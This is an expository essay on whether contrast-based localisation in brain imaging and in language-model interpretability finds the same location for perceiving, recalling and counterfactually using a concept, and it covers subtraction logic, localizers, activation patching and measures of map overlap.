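# Does Contrast-Based Localisation Find the Same Place for Perceiving, Recalling and Using a Concept?

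## What is being located, and what "the same place" can mean

Functional localisation means finding which part of a brain, or of an artificial neural network, a particular concept or task depends on. Neuroscientists do this with brain scanners and, in a few hospitals, with electrodes. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside AI models, do similar work on language models. Both groups rely on contrasts, in which they take the activity in a condition that engages the concept and subtract the activity in a matched condition that does not. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) models its search for a concept inside an image generator on a brain-scanning experiment, element by element, and then uses the result to erase the concept.

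A contrast always comes from some task, though, and people and models do different things with the same concept. With the Eiffel Tower, for example, someone can look at it or read its name, recall that it is in Paris, or work out what language the signs around it would be in if it stood in Rome. All three tasks involve the tower, but an experimenter might not find the concept in the same place each time, and "place" has at least five meanings.

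### Seeing the tower, recalling its city, moving it to Rome

For a brain, perceiving the Eiffel Tower means sensing it, when light from the tower or a photograph of it reaches the eye. The closest a text-only model comes is reading the tower's name or a description of it, which is quite different. Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept* reports that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to tiny details, and cells further along respond to whole objects. Some cells in the medial temporal lobe (the hippocampus and the cortex around it) respond to a particular person in a photograph and also to that person's written or spoken name. Because a text model starts with the name, the fairer comparison is with a person reading the words "Eiffel Tower". A brain study that uses photographs will pick up a good deal of processing that has no counterpart in the model.

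Recall means retrieving a concept, or a fact about it, that the input does not supply. The question "Which city is the Eiffel Tower in?" names the tower, so only the city has to be recalled. The prompt "Picture the best-known iron tower in France" requires recalling the tower itself. Answering the city question also involves reading the tower's name, so a map of recall made this way will partly reflect reading unless the control condition removes it.

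For people there is a further division. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) separates semantic memory, which holds general knowledge, from episodic memory, which holds personal experience. Its example is a child who learns in class that Paris is the capital of France, then remembers the fact but forgets the classroom. Knowing which city the Eiffel Tower is in is semantic memory, while remembering an afternoon spent queueing for its lift is episodic. A language model has no personal experience of this kind to remember.

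Counterfactual use means reasoning or imagining with the concept under a premise that one knows to be false or is told to treat as false. One way to answer the Rome question is to keep the tower in mind, replace Paris with Rome, and get from Rome to Italy to Italian. But a solver can also skip the tower, because "Rome" and "signs" are enough to produce "Italian". A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that anything about the tower was active.

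A question can also take several steps without being counterfactual. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) asked language models for the capital of the country that contains the Kharga Oasis. Answering takes two steps, but every premise is true. Results from such questions tell us much more about how a model uses a fact than about how it does so when a premise contradicts what it knows.

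The parallel between brain and model is also weakest for counterfactuals. In people, counterfactual thought often means imagining how one's own past might have gone, or building a scene that never happened. Arruda and Quian Quiroga report that people with damage to the hippocampus have striking difficulty generating future or fictitious scenarios. Answering "Italian" may involve no scene, in a person or in a model. If a brain study and a model study disagree about counterfactuals, the reason may be that they used different tasks.

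### What researchers can measure in a brain

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks oxygen in the blood. When neurons in a patch of the brain become more active, the blood supplies more oxygen than they use, and the scanner detects the surplus of oxygenated blood. The signal is slow and faint. *Making Sense of Real-Time Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging (rtfMRI) and rtfMRI Neurofeedback* reports that it peaks about 5 to 6 seconds after the activity and changes by around 0.5% to 1.5% in most areas.

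Each voxel in the image covers a small cube of tissue. Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?* puts about a million brain cells in each, but the number depends on the size of the cube. *Spatial ICA reveals functional activity hidden from traditional fMRI GLM-based analyses* cites a density of 25,000 to 30,000 neurons per cubic millimetre of human cortex, or 200,000 to 240,000 neurons in a cube 2 mm on a side. *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements* treats the signal from a voxel as a weighted average over the neurons in and near it. On this model, two entirely different sets of neurons within one voxel can give the same reading.

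Logothetis (2012), in *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI*, points out that the fMRI signal cannot easily separate bottom-up from top-down activity and may confuse excitation with inhibition. A sharper scanner would not remove this limit. Input from the eyes drives the visual cortex when somebody sees the Eiffel Tower, and input from elsewhere in the brain drives it when they picture the tower from memory, so the signal in the same voxel could rise both times for different reasons.

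Single-neuron recording avoids the averaging. Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in people with severe epilepsy to find where the seizures start, and some of these patients volunteer for experiments while the electrodes are in place. Microwires on the electrodes, each thinner than a hair, measure a neuron's firing rate in spikes per second.

In *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain*, Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried (2015) describe a neuron in a patient's hippocampus that fired at 13.1 spikes per second for a photograph of a relative and at 3.6 for the Eiffel Tower, no different from its resting rate. After the patient saw a composite picture of the relative in front of the tower, the neuron fired at an average of 7.6 spikes per second for the tower alone. A whole session took about half an hour, so a neuron can come to respond to the tower in less time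 than that. A response to the tower also doesn't establish what a neuron is selective for. Arruda and Quian Quiroga show one in the parahippocampal gyrus, next to the hippocampus, that seems selective for places, because it fired to the tower and also to the Tower of Pisa, the Sydney Opera House and an ordinary house.

The method's weakness is its coverage. Ison and colleagues recorded 613 units (single neurons, or small groups that the electrode could not tell apart) in 14 patients. The medial temporal lobe has about a billion neurons, and *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept* estimates that at most a million of them fire for any one concept, perhaps far fewer. Failing to find a neuron for the tower is therefore very weak evidence that none exists. fMRI cannot make up for the limited coverage, because neighbouring neurons in this region usually respond to unrelated things.

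### What researchers can measure in a language model

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, stacks of layers with the same design. For each token the model keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer changes it by addition:

stream after the layer = stream before it + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

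The attention heads carry information from one token's stream to another's. In the usual left-to-right models, a head can draw only on the current token and earlier ones. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works within a single token's stream, after the heads have added their output. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a head that brings "Golden Gate" into the stream at "Bridge", where an MLP then combines the pieces into a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge.

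An MLP consists of thousands of neurons, which are not cells. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, define one as a pair of vectors: one detects a pattern in the stream, and the other is what the neuron writes back. How strongly it writes on a given prompt is a single number, its activation. (Usage varies. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, a "Unit Neuron" is a whole linear module.)

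The two vectors are parameters, which are fixed after training, while the activation is computed afresh for each prompt. Parameters and activations are easy to confuse, and Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Weight Patching* why they should be kept separate. A component can look crucial because it gathers or amplifies a signal from earlier layers, even when the parameters that hold the ability are elsewhere. They therefore keep the prompt fixed and copy a component's parameters from a model specialised for some behaviour into one that isn't, to see what behaviour transfers with them.

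A concept can also be distributed over many neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces work on this idea back to Hinton and colleagues in 1986. A transformer often represents such a concept as a direction, a vector in the space of the residual stream along which the concept varies. Because all layers add to this shared stream, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) notes, it makes sense to look for the same direction at several depths.

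### Five senses of "the same place"

Two tasks that involve the tower might share any of these:

- The same region: one patch of the brain or, in a model, one layer or band of layers.
- The same neurons: individual cells, or individual MLP neurons, that respond in both tasks.
- The same parameters: stored weights whose removal spoils both tasks. The nearest thing in a brain is the strength of its synapses, which neither fMRI nor microelectrodes measure.
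- The same layer and token position: one point in the computation, say layer 12 at the last token of the tower's name. A brain has only a loose counterpart, a region at a certain moment after the stimulus.
- The same direction: one pattern across many units, whichever units produce it.

Region is the loosest of the five, and two tasks can activate the same region but almost entirely separate parts of it. The right temporo-parietal junction, a patch of cortex above and behind the ear, is active both when people think about others' beliefs and when something unexpected pulls their attention. In *Distinct Regions of Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Are Selective for Theory of Mind*, eleven people showed both effects, and on average only 3% of their active voxels responded to both.

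Language models show something similar at the scale of layers and neurons. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 46 tasks in six models and found that different domains, such as language and physical reasoning, used the same layers but largely different neurons. Knocking out the neurons most selective for a language task cut performance on other language tasks by 20.4%, and on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. The paper measured overlap among only the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, so a looser cut-off might show more overlap.

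Comparing activity at the same layer and position can show agreement that the model's design guarantees. In a left-to-right model, the stream at a token depends only on the text up to and including that token. "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Eiffel Tower is the subject of this painting" therefore produce identical activity at "Tower" in every layer, and a researcher who measures there will find perfect agreement between reading and recall. The Rome question avoids this problem only because it begins with "if", which changes the text before "Tower".

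An invented example shows how two locations can be the same place in one sense but not in another. One layer has three neurons, and the stream has two coordinates. Neuron A writes (1, 0), neuron B writes (0, 1) and neuron C writes (2, 1), each multiplied by the neuron's activation. The table gives the activations at the last token of three prompts.

| What the model is doing | A | B | C | What the layer adds |
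|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading "the Eiffel Tower" | 2 | 1 | 0 | (2, 1) |
| Recalling the tower's city | 0 | 0 | 1 | (2, 1) |
| Answering the Rome question | 1 | −2 | 0 | (1, −2) |

All three tasks share a region, a layer and a token position. Reading and recall add exactly the same vector, so a researcher who compares directions will report a match, while one who compares neurons, or the weights behind them, will find nothing in common. For reading and the Rome question, the results are reversed, because both use neurons A and B but add vectors at right angles (2 × 1 + 1 × −2 = 0). Both researchers are correct in each case because they are comparing different things.

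A component shared between tasks may still have a different role in each. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) starts from evidence that different tasks reuse the same attention heads, and notes that which facts a head responds to and how its output affects later components could still change with the task.

### Why it matters

Researchers usually locate a concept with one task and then rely on that location for other tasks. Neuroscientists use the location mostly for explanation. They treat a region that responds to photographs of a particular tower as "the place for" that tower, then examine the same region when people remember or imagine the tower.

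In AI, engineers use locations to decide which weights to change when they edit a fact. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) notes that most of this work concerns plain factual associations, which have a clear target and established measures of success, and that it remains open whether findings about factual recall hold more generally. A single edit can work for both a direct question and a two-step question only if the model retrieves the fact from the same place for both. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) measures this by comparing the memory component that dominates when a model answers a question directly with the one it uses when the same fact is the second step of a longer question.

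Elhelo and colleagues found that the models they tested relied on different parameters for the same fact when the form of the question changed. They warn that an edit aimed at one form may not change the model's answers to the others. For example, an engineer could edit a model to answer "Rome" to "Which city is the Eiffel Tower in?" and still get "Paris" when the question is multiple-choice.

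## Designing the contrast and computing the map

Neuroscientists developed the contrast procedure decades before anyone applied it to language models, and they have argued at length about its faults. Its six steps are much the same in both fields.

### From two conditions to a map

Suppose a researcher wants to find where in the brain people recall which city the Eiffel Tower is in.

1. Choose the target condition. People in the scanner read "Which city is the Eiffel Tower in?" and answer in their heads.
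2. Match the control. The ideal control has everything in the target condition except the recall. Rest is a poor choice, because people at rest are not reading, and they think about whatever comes to mind. "Is 'Eiffel Tower' written in capitals?" is better, since it keeps the name and the reading. It still isn't perfect. Some people will think of Paris anyway, and the subtraction will then remove part of what the researcher is looking for.
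3. Record. Each person does both tasks many times in a mixed order, and the researcher estimates every voxel's response to each task.
4. Score each voxel. The usual score is a t-value, which is the difference between the voxel's two average responses divided by the standard error of that difference.
5. Correct for the number of comparisons. With 100,000 voxels and the conventional threshold of p < 0.05, about 5,000 voxels will pass by chance even if recall changes nothing. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.0000005 here, which keeps out false alarms but misses weak effects. Controlling the false discovery rate is more lenient. It aims to keep false alarms to, say, 5% of the voxels that pass.
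6. Select. The researcher keeps either the voxels above the corrected threshold or a fixed number, such as the 100 with the highest scores. A threshold can return nothing at all, while a fixed number always returns something, whether or not any voxel is selective.

In practice, the averages in step 4 come from a general linear model, which Friston (1998) describes in *Imaging neuroscience* as a linear sum of explanatory variables. Each voxel gets one weight for the recall trials, another for the capitals trials and others for nuisances such as head movement. The contrast is the difference between the first two weights.

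The resulting map can show that a region becomes active during recall, but, as *Three Research Strategies of Neuroscience and the Future of Legal Imaging Evidence* points out, it doesn't follow that people are recalling something whenever the region is active. *The current state of the art in imaging thoughts* surveys a database of 733 experiments by Brodmann area, a numbered division of the cortex based on cell structure. A few areas looked specialised, but most became active in very different tasks. Brodmann areas are large, so the tasks may still have used different parts of the same area.

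### Subtraction and pure insertion

The classic example of subtraction is *Positron emission tomographic studies of the cortical anatomy of single-word processing* (Petersen, Fox and colleagues, 1988). It used positron emission tomography (PET), which follows a radioactive tracer in the blood, to measure blood flow during four tasks, each adding a step to the one before. People stared at a fixation point, then saw or heard nouns without responding, then repeated each noun aloud, and finally said a use for it, such as "eat" for "cake". Subtracting the blood flow in each task from that in the next should isolate the activity due to word perception, then speech, then meaning.

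A companion paper, *Positron emission tomographic studies of the processing of single words*, reports that hearing or seeing words activated areas specific to that sense, speaking activated motor and premotor areas, and tasks that required attention or processing meaning activated other areas. But in *Practice-related changes in human brain functional anatomy during nonmotor learning*, Raichle, Fiez and colleagues compared saying a verb for a noun with repeating the noun, and found that brain activity changed once people had practised. The same pair of tasks can therefore produce different maps before and after practice.

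Subtraction isolates a process only if adding that process leaves the others unchanged, an assumption known as pure insertion. *A Non-cognitive Behavioral Model for Interpreting Functional Neuroimaging Studies* describes it as the idea that separable mental processes exist and, to a first order, do not influence one another. Saying a use for "cake" involves reading "cake", and the subtraction removes the reading only if people read the word just as they do when repeating it. Someone searching for a verb may well dwell on the noun. Part of the activity from reading then remains in the difference and can be mistaken for processing of meaning.

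In *The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (1996), Friston and colleagues argued that pure insertion does not hold for how the brain carries out cognitive processes. In an invented example of the problem, people see either a patch of colour or an object, and either say "yes" or name what they see. The table gives the activity in one region.

| | Says "yes" | Names it | Naming adds |
|---|---|---|---|
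| Colour | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| Object | 13 | 19 | 6 |

An experimenter who ran only the object conditions would attribute all 6 units to naming. Judging by the colour conditions, naming alone accounts for 2. The other 4 appear only when people recognise and name an object at the same time, so they are an interaction between the two processes: (19 − 13) − (12 − 10) = 4.

Friston and colleagues found that recognising objects activated the inferotemporal cortex, on the lower side of the temporal lobe, and that this activation depended heavily on whether people also retrieved the object's name. Retrieving a name did not activate the region by itself. Researchers could therefore have concluded from a subtraction using colours that the region plays no part in naming, and from one using objects that it does.

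The same could easily happen with the Eiffel Tower. If people read the tower's name more carefully when they have to recall its city, subtracting the reading map from the recall map will leave activity in the reading areas. A researcher might then mistake this extra reading activity for evidence that perception and recall share a location. A contrast between counterfactual use and recall has a similar weakness, because being told that the tower is in Rome may change how people retrieve Paris.

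Pure insertion may still be a fair approximation for some processes. *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory* combines scans of healthy people with evidence from a patient, JB, who had a selective short-term memory deficit. It concludes that the logic of subtraction works at least for phonological short-term memory, the brief storage of speech sounds, but says that semantic operations may differ. Recalling the city of a famous tower is a semantic operation, so the paper's support for subtraction doesn't extend to it.

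### Factorial and conjunction designs

Friston and colleagues proposed testing for interactions instead of assuming there are none. In a factorial design the experimenter crosses two factors, so that each level of one occurs with each level of the other, as in the table above. The main effect of naming is its average effect over colours and objects, (2 + 6) / 2 = 4. The interaction is the difference between the effect for colours and the effect for objects, 6 − 2, which also happens to be 4.

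This design can test whether a concept has the same location in different tasks. An experimenter could cross the landmark (the Eiffel Tower or the Colosseum) with the task (reading its name, recalling its city, or reasoning about what would follow if it stood elsewhere). If a region responds 5 units more to the tower than to the Colosseum in all three tasks, there is a main effect of landmark and no interaction. If the difference is 5 units in reading and recall but 0 in the counterfactual task, there is an interaction, and the region's extra response to the tower depends on the task. An experiment that used only the tower could not distinguish this interaction from a general difference between easy and hard questions.

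Friston's 1998 review describes an experiment in which the stimulus stayed the same while the task changed. People watched moving dots and sometimes had to look for changes in speed, although the speed never changed. When they were looking for changes, activity in the motion area V5 rose more steeply with activity in the early visual areas than when they just watched, so attention had changed how V5 responded to its input.

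The drawback is that an interaction needs more data than a simple difference. It compares four averages rather than two, so each average uses half as many trials if the total stays fixed. If trials are independent and equally noisy, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of a simple difference, so detecting an interaction of the same size takes about four times as many trials.

Conjunction designs look for what several contrasts have in common. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* describes the basic version, in which two tasks have different inputs and outputs but engage similar processes in between. For example, *Interference during the retrieval of arithmetic and lexico-semantic knowledge* used an arithmetic task and a word task. In each, it contrasted trials that had a related, misleading wrong answer with trials that had an unrelated one.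 It then used a conjunction analysis to look for regions where both contrasts were significant.

A strict conjunction uses the lower of a voxel's two contrast scores. If the threshold is t = 3, a voxel with scores of 5.1 and 3.4 passes, but one with 9 and 1 fails, even though its average is higher. The result doesn't rely on a single subtraction, but it can still reflect a fault that both contrasts share. If the target questions are harder than the controls in both tasks, areas that respond to difficulty will pass.

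### The dispute over localizers

A functional localizer is a short, fixed contrast that picks out a region in each person. The experimenter then tests that region with other data. The standard localizer for face areas, for example, compares faces with objects. In 2006 the journal *NeuroImage* published an exchange about this practice.

In "A critique of functional localisers", Friston and colleagues argued that a localizer is often part of a factorial design that the experimenter has run separately. Including the same conditions in the main experiment would show, in a single context, where the main effect is and whether it interacts with other factors. They also thought that localizers could give a biased picture, because an experimenter who looks only inside a chosen region will miss effects outside it, and averaging over the region can hide differences within it.

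In "Divide and conquer", Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher replied in favour of finding regions separately in each person. The face area, for instance, is in a slightly different place in each person, so lining brains up by anatomy and averaging them blurs it. Finding the region individually avoids this blurring, replaces thousands of statistical tests with one or a few, and lets different laboratories study the same region.

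Both sides had to deal with circularity. If an experimenter scores 10,000 voxels of pure noise and keeps the top 100, those 100 will on average score about 2.7 standard errors above zero. In new data, the same voxels will average zero. A separate localizer solves this by using one set of data to select voxels and another to test them. A balanced factorial design can also solve it, because selecting voxels by their main effect does not bias the estimate of the interaction.

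The critics' point about effects outside the region seems the more serious one for comparing perception with recall. A researcher who looks for recall only in the region found with photographs may well see some activity there but will miss any recall activity elsewhere. Saxe and colleagues' method can still work if the researcher runs a separate localizer for each task.

### The same procedure in a language model

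In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) applied a localizer for the brain's language areas to 18 language models. The target condition was 240 sentences of 12 words each, and the control was 240 strings of 12 non-words. They fed each one to the model separately and recorded the residual stream as it left every layer. Each unit is one coordinate of the stream at one layer, rather than an MLP neuron, so a model such as Llama 3 8B, with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates, has 131,072 units. Because each layer adds to the stream, the same coordinate often has similar values in neighbouring layers, so the units are far from independent.

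Each unit has a value at every token, but the researchers needed one value per stimulus. For the language localizer, they used the value at the last token, which can reflect everything before it. They averaged over all tokens for two other localizers, one comparing hard with easy arithmetic and the other comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. The choice could matter a great deal for a concept like the Eiffel Tower, because an average would mix the tokens where the model processes the tower's name with those where it recalls the city.

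They then ran a Welch t-test on each unit, which allows the two conditions to differ in variance:

t = (mean for sentences − mean for non-words) / √(variance for sentences / 240 + variance for non-words / 240)

Suppose unit A averages 0.9 for sentences and 0.5 for non-words, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6. Its t-value is 0.4 / 0.065, or about 6.2. Unit B averages 5 and 3, with standard deviations of 12 and 9, so its t-value is 2 / 0.97, or about 2.1. Unit A ranks higher because its responses vary much less, even though the difference between its means is a fifth of unit B's.

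Finally, they kept the units with the highest positive t-values, usually the top 1%, or about 1,311 units in Llama 3 8B. This excludes units whose activation is reliably lower for sentences. They corrected for false discoveries when they measured how selective each layer was, but not when they chose the units. Since about 6,550 of 131,072 units would pass p < 0.05 by chance, a list of 1,311 is not in itself evidence that the model has specialised units.

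Tests on new stimuli provide better evidence. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested the selected units on new sentences, scrambled words, grammatical sentences made of non-words, and scrambled non-words. These four conditions vary word meaning and grammar independently. The units' response profile was similar to that of the human language areas, which respond most to sentences and least to scrambled non-words. The units also responded less to arithmetic and computer code than to sentences.

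The control is harder to match in a model than in a person. Tokenizers usually break unfamiliar strings into more pieces, so AlKhamissi and colleagues cut every stimulus to at most 12 tokens. This equalises the length but probably leaves fewer than 12 non-words in each control string. Small stimulus sets are another problem. The false-belief localizer has only 10 stories per condition, and the units it selected were scattered over more layers than the language units. They suggest this may be because there are so few stories.

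Other researchers have since changed the models and the contrasts. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) looks at particular points of grammar rather than language as a whole. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, ran the arithmetic and false-belief contrasts on 11 language models and 5 vision-language models with up to 90 billion parameters. Their ablation results made them doubt that the method had found the right units. They recommend adding multiplication, division and logic puzzles to the arithmetic set. For social reasoning, they suggest adding a contrast between 48 stories about someone in pain and the same stories with the pain removed, and keeping only the units that both contrasts select (a conjunction).

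### Directions and patching

The same two sets of prompts can also give a direction. The researcher picks a layer and a token position, averages the stream over each set, and subtracts:

direction = average stream for target prompts − average stream for control prompts

The resulting direction has 4,096 numbers, one for each coordinate, and the researcher keeps them all. To score a new prompt, they take the dot product of its stream and the direction. In the example above, unit A would contribute 0.4 to the direction and unit B would contribute 2. B gets five times A's weight because its average changes more, although the t-test ranks A higher for being more reliable.

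Researchers can sometimes detect a concept along a direction across many units when they can't detect it in any single unit. Suppose the target prompts raise every one of 4,096 units by 0.05, against independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. With 240 prompts in each condition, the expected t-value for any unit is only about 0.5, but the two conditions are 0.05 × √4,096 = 3.2 standard deviations apart along the true direction. Because the researcher has to estimate that direction from noisy averages, the separation on new prompts falls to about 1.5 standard deviations, which is still easy to detect.

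Both methods depend on the control, though. If the target prompts are more formal than the control prompts, the direction will partly represent formality.

Activation patching uses a different contrast, between an intact run of the model and a corrupted one. The intact prompt might be "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and the corrupted one the same sentence about the Colosseum. The researcher first measures how strongly the model favours "Paris" over "Rome" in each run, using the difference between the two words' logits, the scores that the model turns into probabilities. They then run the corrupted prompt again, copy in one activation from the intact run, and see how far the output moves towards "Paris":

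recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (intact − corrupted)

If the difference is 4 in the intact run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 after patching, the recovery is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 75%. Repeating this at every layer and token position gives a map. (Causal tracing, which some researchers use to locate facts before editing them, is a version of this in which noise corrupts the name.)

A t-value or a direction shows where activity differs between conditions, whether or not the model uses the difference. Patching shows which activations can change the answer, but it too finds only what differs between the prompt and its control. The tower and the Colosseum are both European landmarks, so an activation that represents only "European landmark" would be the same in both runs, and copying it would change nothing. Corrupting the prompt with the name of a French footballer instead would give a different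 map.

### Editing the concept out of the picture

In brain experiments with photographs, control pictures often differ from the target pictures in too many ways. Pictures of surfing contain water, people and unusual poses, so a region that responds to any of these will look like a surfing region if surfing pictures are compared with pictures in general. *From Activation to Causality*, by Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, introduced a program called BrainCause to test for this. The current version of the paper, *From Activation to Specificity* (2026), renames the program BrainTRACE and replaces "causality" with "specificity", which is more accurate because the program changes pictures and never interferes with the brain.

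For each concept, BrainCause generates pictures that contain it and pictures of related things without it. It also edits the concept out of the first set while keeping the rest of each picture as similar as possible. For the concept "text", for example, it replaces the writing on a sign with shapes or paint. A vision-language model checks whether the concept is present. The process makes about 1,000 pictures per concept.

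A separate model predicts how each voxel would respond to these pictures, which nobody viewed in a scanner. The model is based on fMRI recordings from eight people who each viewed about 10,000 ordinary photographs. The researchers dropped voxels for which the correlation between predicted and measured responses was below 0.2. This threshold is low, since a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variance. The predictions may also contain the same confusion the test is meant to expose. If surfers almost always appear with the sea in the original photographs, the model had little data on how a voxel responds to one without the other.

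Each voxel's specificity score is the average of two differences. The first is its average response to pictures of the concept minus its average response to the ten related pictures that activate it most. The second is its response to each picture of the concept minus its strongest response to any edited version of that picture, averaged over all pictures of the concept. The researchers choose a region with one set of pictures and evaluate it with another.

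They tried this on 260 concepts in one person. When they chose regions by activation alone, 73.4% of the concepts got a region with a negative specificity score on the new pictures. The paper counts these as false positives and the other 26.6% as true positives. When they chose by specificity instead and reported no region for concepts that failed on the first set of pictures, false positives fell to 23% and true positives rose to 38.7%.

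These figures are shares of all 260 concepts, and the method reported no region for the remaining 38.3%. About 37% of the reported regions failed (23 / (23 + 38.7)). Many of the failures involved broad properties such as sky and reflections, often because the supposedly concept-free pictures still contained them.

The criterion is also strict. Suppose a region averages 1.0 for surfing and 0.2 for all the related pictures, but 1.1 for the ten related pictures that activate it most. The first part of its score is negative, so the region may count as a false positive even though it usually responds far more to surfing. The figure of 73.4% therefore means that related or edited pictures could activate most of the regions about as strongly as their concept did, or more strongly. It does not mean that those regions had no preference for their concept.

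The researchers also checked the method against real fMRI recordings. For each method's 50 best concepts, the average score against related pictures was 0.71 standard deviations with the specificity method and 0.27 with MindSimulator, an earlier method based on activation. This suggests the improvement isn't just a product of the predictions. The evidence for individual concepts is weaker. Of 260 regions tested for significance, 173 passed against generated related pictures but only 47 against real ones. The researchers attribute much of the shortfall to the recordings, which contain few suitable photographs for many concepts.

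BrainCause uses the word "counterfactual" for its edited pictures, not for the participants' task. Participants looked at photographs in the scanner, and nobody asked them to imagine a sign without writing or a beach without surfers. BrainCause therefore provides evidence about where people perceive a concept, and a good control for finding that place, but no evidence about where they use the concept in counterfactual reasoning.

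## Deciding whether two maps agree

Suppose a researcher has one map from people reading the Eiffel Tower's name and another from people recalling its city. The maps won't match exactly, because even repeating a single task gives a somewhat different map each time. To interpret the mismatch, the researcher needs a measure of agreement, the value it would take by chance, and the value it would take if both tasks used exactly the same place. Five measures are common:

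| Measure | What the researcher compares | Sense of "same place" |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | The lists of voxels or units that each task selects | Same units; in fMRI, the same small patches of tissue |
| Correlation of whole maps | Every contrast score, without a threshold | Same region, or the same units to the same degree |
| Distance between centres | The middle or the peak of each active area | Same region; in a model, the same depth |
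| Pattern similarity | The activity patterns for one concept in the two tasks | Same direction |
| Cross-task decoding | A decoder's accuracy on one task after training on the other | Same direction |

None of these compares parameters. In a model, the researcher fixes the token position, and often the layer, before making the comparison.

### Counting shared units

Suppose reading and recall each select the top 1% of a model's 131,072 units, or 1,310 units, and the two lists share 400. Because the lists are equally long, the overlap is 400 / 1,310, or 31%.

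Lists that come from a statistical threshold usually differ in length. Researchers then use the Dice coefficient, which *Spatial Bayesian GLM on the cortical surface produces reliable task activations* defines as the number of shared locations divided by the average number in each map:

Dice = 2 × shared / (size of A + size of B)

The Jaccard coefficient, which *Reliability of the fMRI-based assessment of self-evaluation* sets beside it, divides the shared locations by all the locations that appear in either map:

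Jaccard = shared / (size of A + size of B − shared)

In the example, Dice is 31% but Jaccard is 400 / 2,220, or 18%. Anyone comparing overlaps from two studies has to check which coefficient each used.

If each task picked its 1,310 units at random from the 131,072 available, any unit on one list would have a 1% chance of appearing on the other, so the lists would share about 13. An overlap of 400 is far more than chance would produce, but those units might respond to almost any change in the text. A stricter baseline is the overlap with the list from an unrelated contrast, such as hard against easy arithmetic. If arithmetic and reading share 380 units, the 400 probably have little to do with the tower.

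The researcher also needs a ceiling for the overlap. To estimate it, they can split the reading prompts in half, run the localizer on each half, and count the units that appear in both lists. If the halves share only 700 units, or 53%, then 53% is about the most that reading could share with any task, and the 31% it shares with recall is more than half of that (400 / 700 = 57%). If the halves shared 1,250 units, or 95%, the same 31% would mean that reading and recall mostly use different units.

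The ceiling is fair only if it is computed from as much data as the comparison between reading and recall. Lists from half the prompts are noisier than lists from all of them, so the researcher should compare a list from half the reading prompts with a list from half the recall prompts. Recall also needs its own ceiling, since its lists may be less repeatable.

The ceiling is often low for brain maps. In *A New Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Localizer for Preoperative Language Mapping*, people completed sentences in two scanning sessions, and the Dice coefficient between sessions was 0.39 to 0.60, depending on the region, baseline and threshold. The paper cites a meta-analysis in which the average across many tasks was 0.48. A Dice coefficient of 0.45 between seeing and recalling would therefore be about what researchers get from repeating one task.

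The shared area can be even less repeatable. *Tactile stimulation designs adapted to clinical settings* mapped where the brain responds to touch on each finger. The areas for neighbouring fingers overlapped, but the shared area in one session matched that in the next by only 36%. A researcher who claims that a particular patch serves both seeing and recall should check that the same patch reappears in new data.

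Overlap also depends on the threshold. To address this, *Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging for Language Preoperative Planning* calculated Dice at many thresholds for two kinds of language map, one from a task and one from people at rest. The best pair of thresholds (z = 3.25 for one map and z = 2 for the other) raised the average Dice coefficient only from 0.248 to 0.256, so the choice of threshold does not explain the poor agreement in that comparison.

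### Comparing whole maps

Correlation needs no cut-off. The researcher correlates each voxel's score in one map with its score in the other, across all voxels. *Robust group- but limited individual-level (longitudinal) reliability* reports both kinds of measure, and calls the correlation a continuous approach because it uses the contrast values themselves. Multiplying every score in one map by one third leaves the correlation unchanged, which is useful when one task produces a weaker signal.

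The result can still mislead if both maps share a control. Suppose the researcher subtracts the same resting scans from both the seeing scans and the recall scans. Random error in the resting scans then enters both maps. If all three sets of scans were equally noisy and contained no signal, the two maps would still correlate at about 0.5. Using separate control scans for each task removes this problem.

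Distance between centres is a cruder measure, but it can detect a small, consistent shift, such as the one between areas for seeing places and areas for remembering them. *Reliability of Task-Based fMRI for Preoperative Planning* measured how far the centre of mass and the peak of each active cluster moved between sessions. Researchers can use this movement to judge how large a shift between tasks must be to be meaningful. Peaks need particular care because, as *Unique Neural Characteristics of Atypical Lateralization of Language in Healthy Individuals* notes, smoothing can move them.

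Two maps can also have the same centre but share no voxels, if one is a disc and the other a ring around it. In a language model, the order of units within a layer is arbitrary, so distance within a layer is meaningless and a researcher can only compare how deep in the network the selected units are.

### Patterns and decoders

Overlap, correlation and distance show only where each task produces activity. Researchers compare patterns of activity to test whether they distinguish the Eiffel Tower from the Colosseum in the same way in both tasks.

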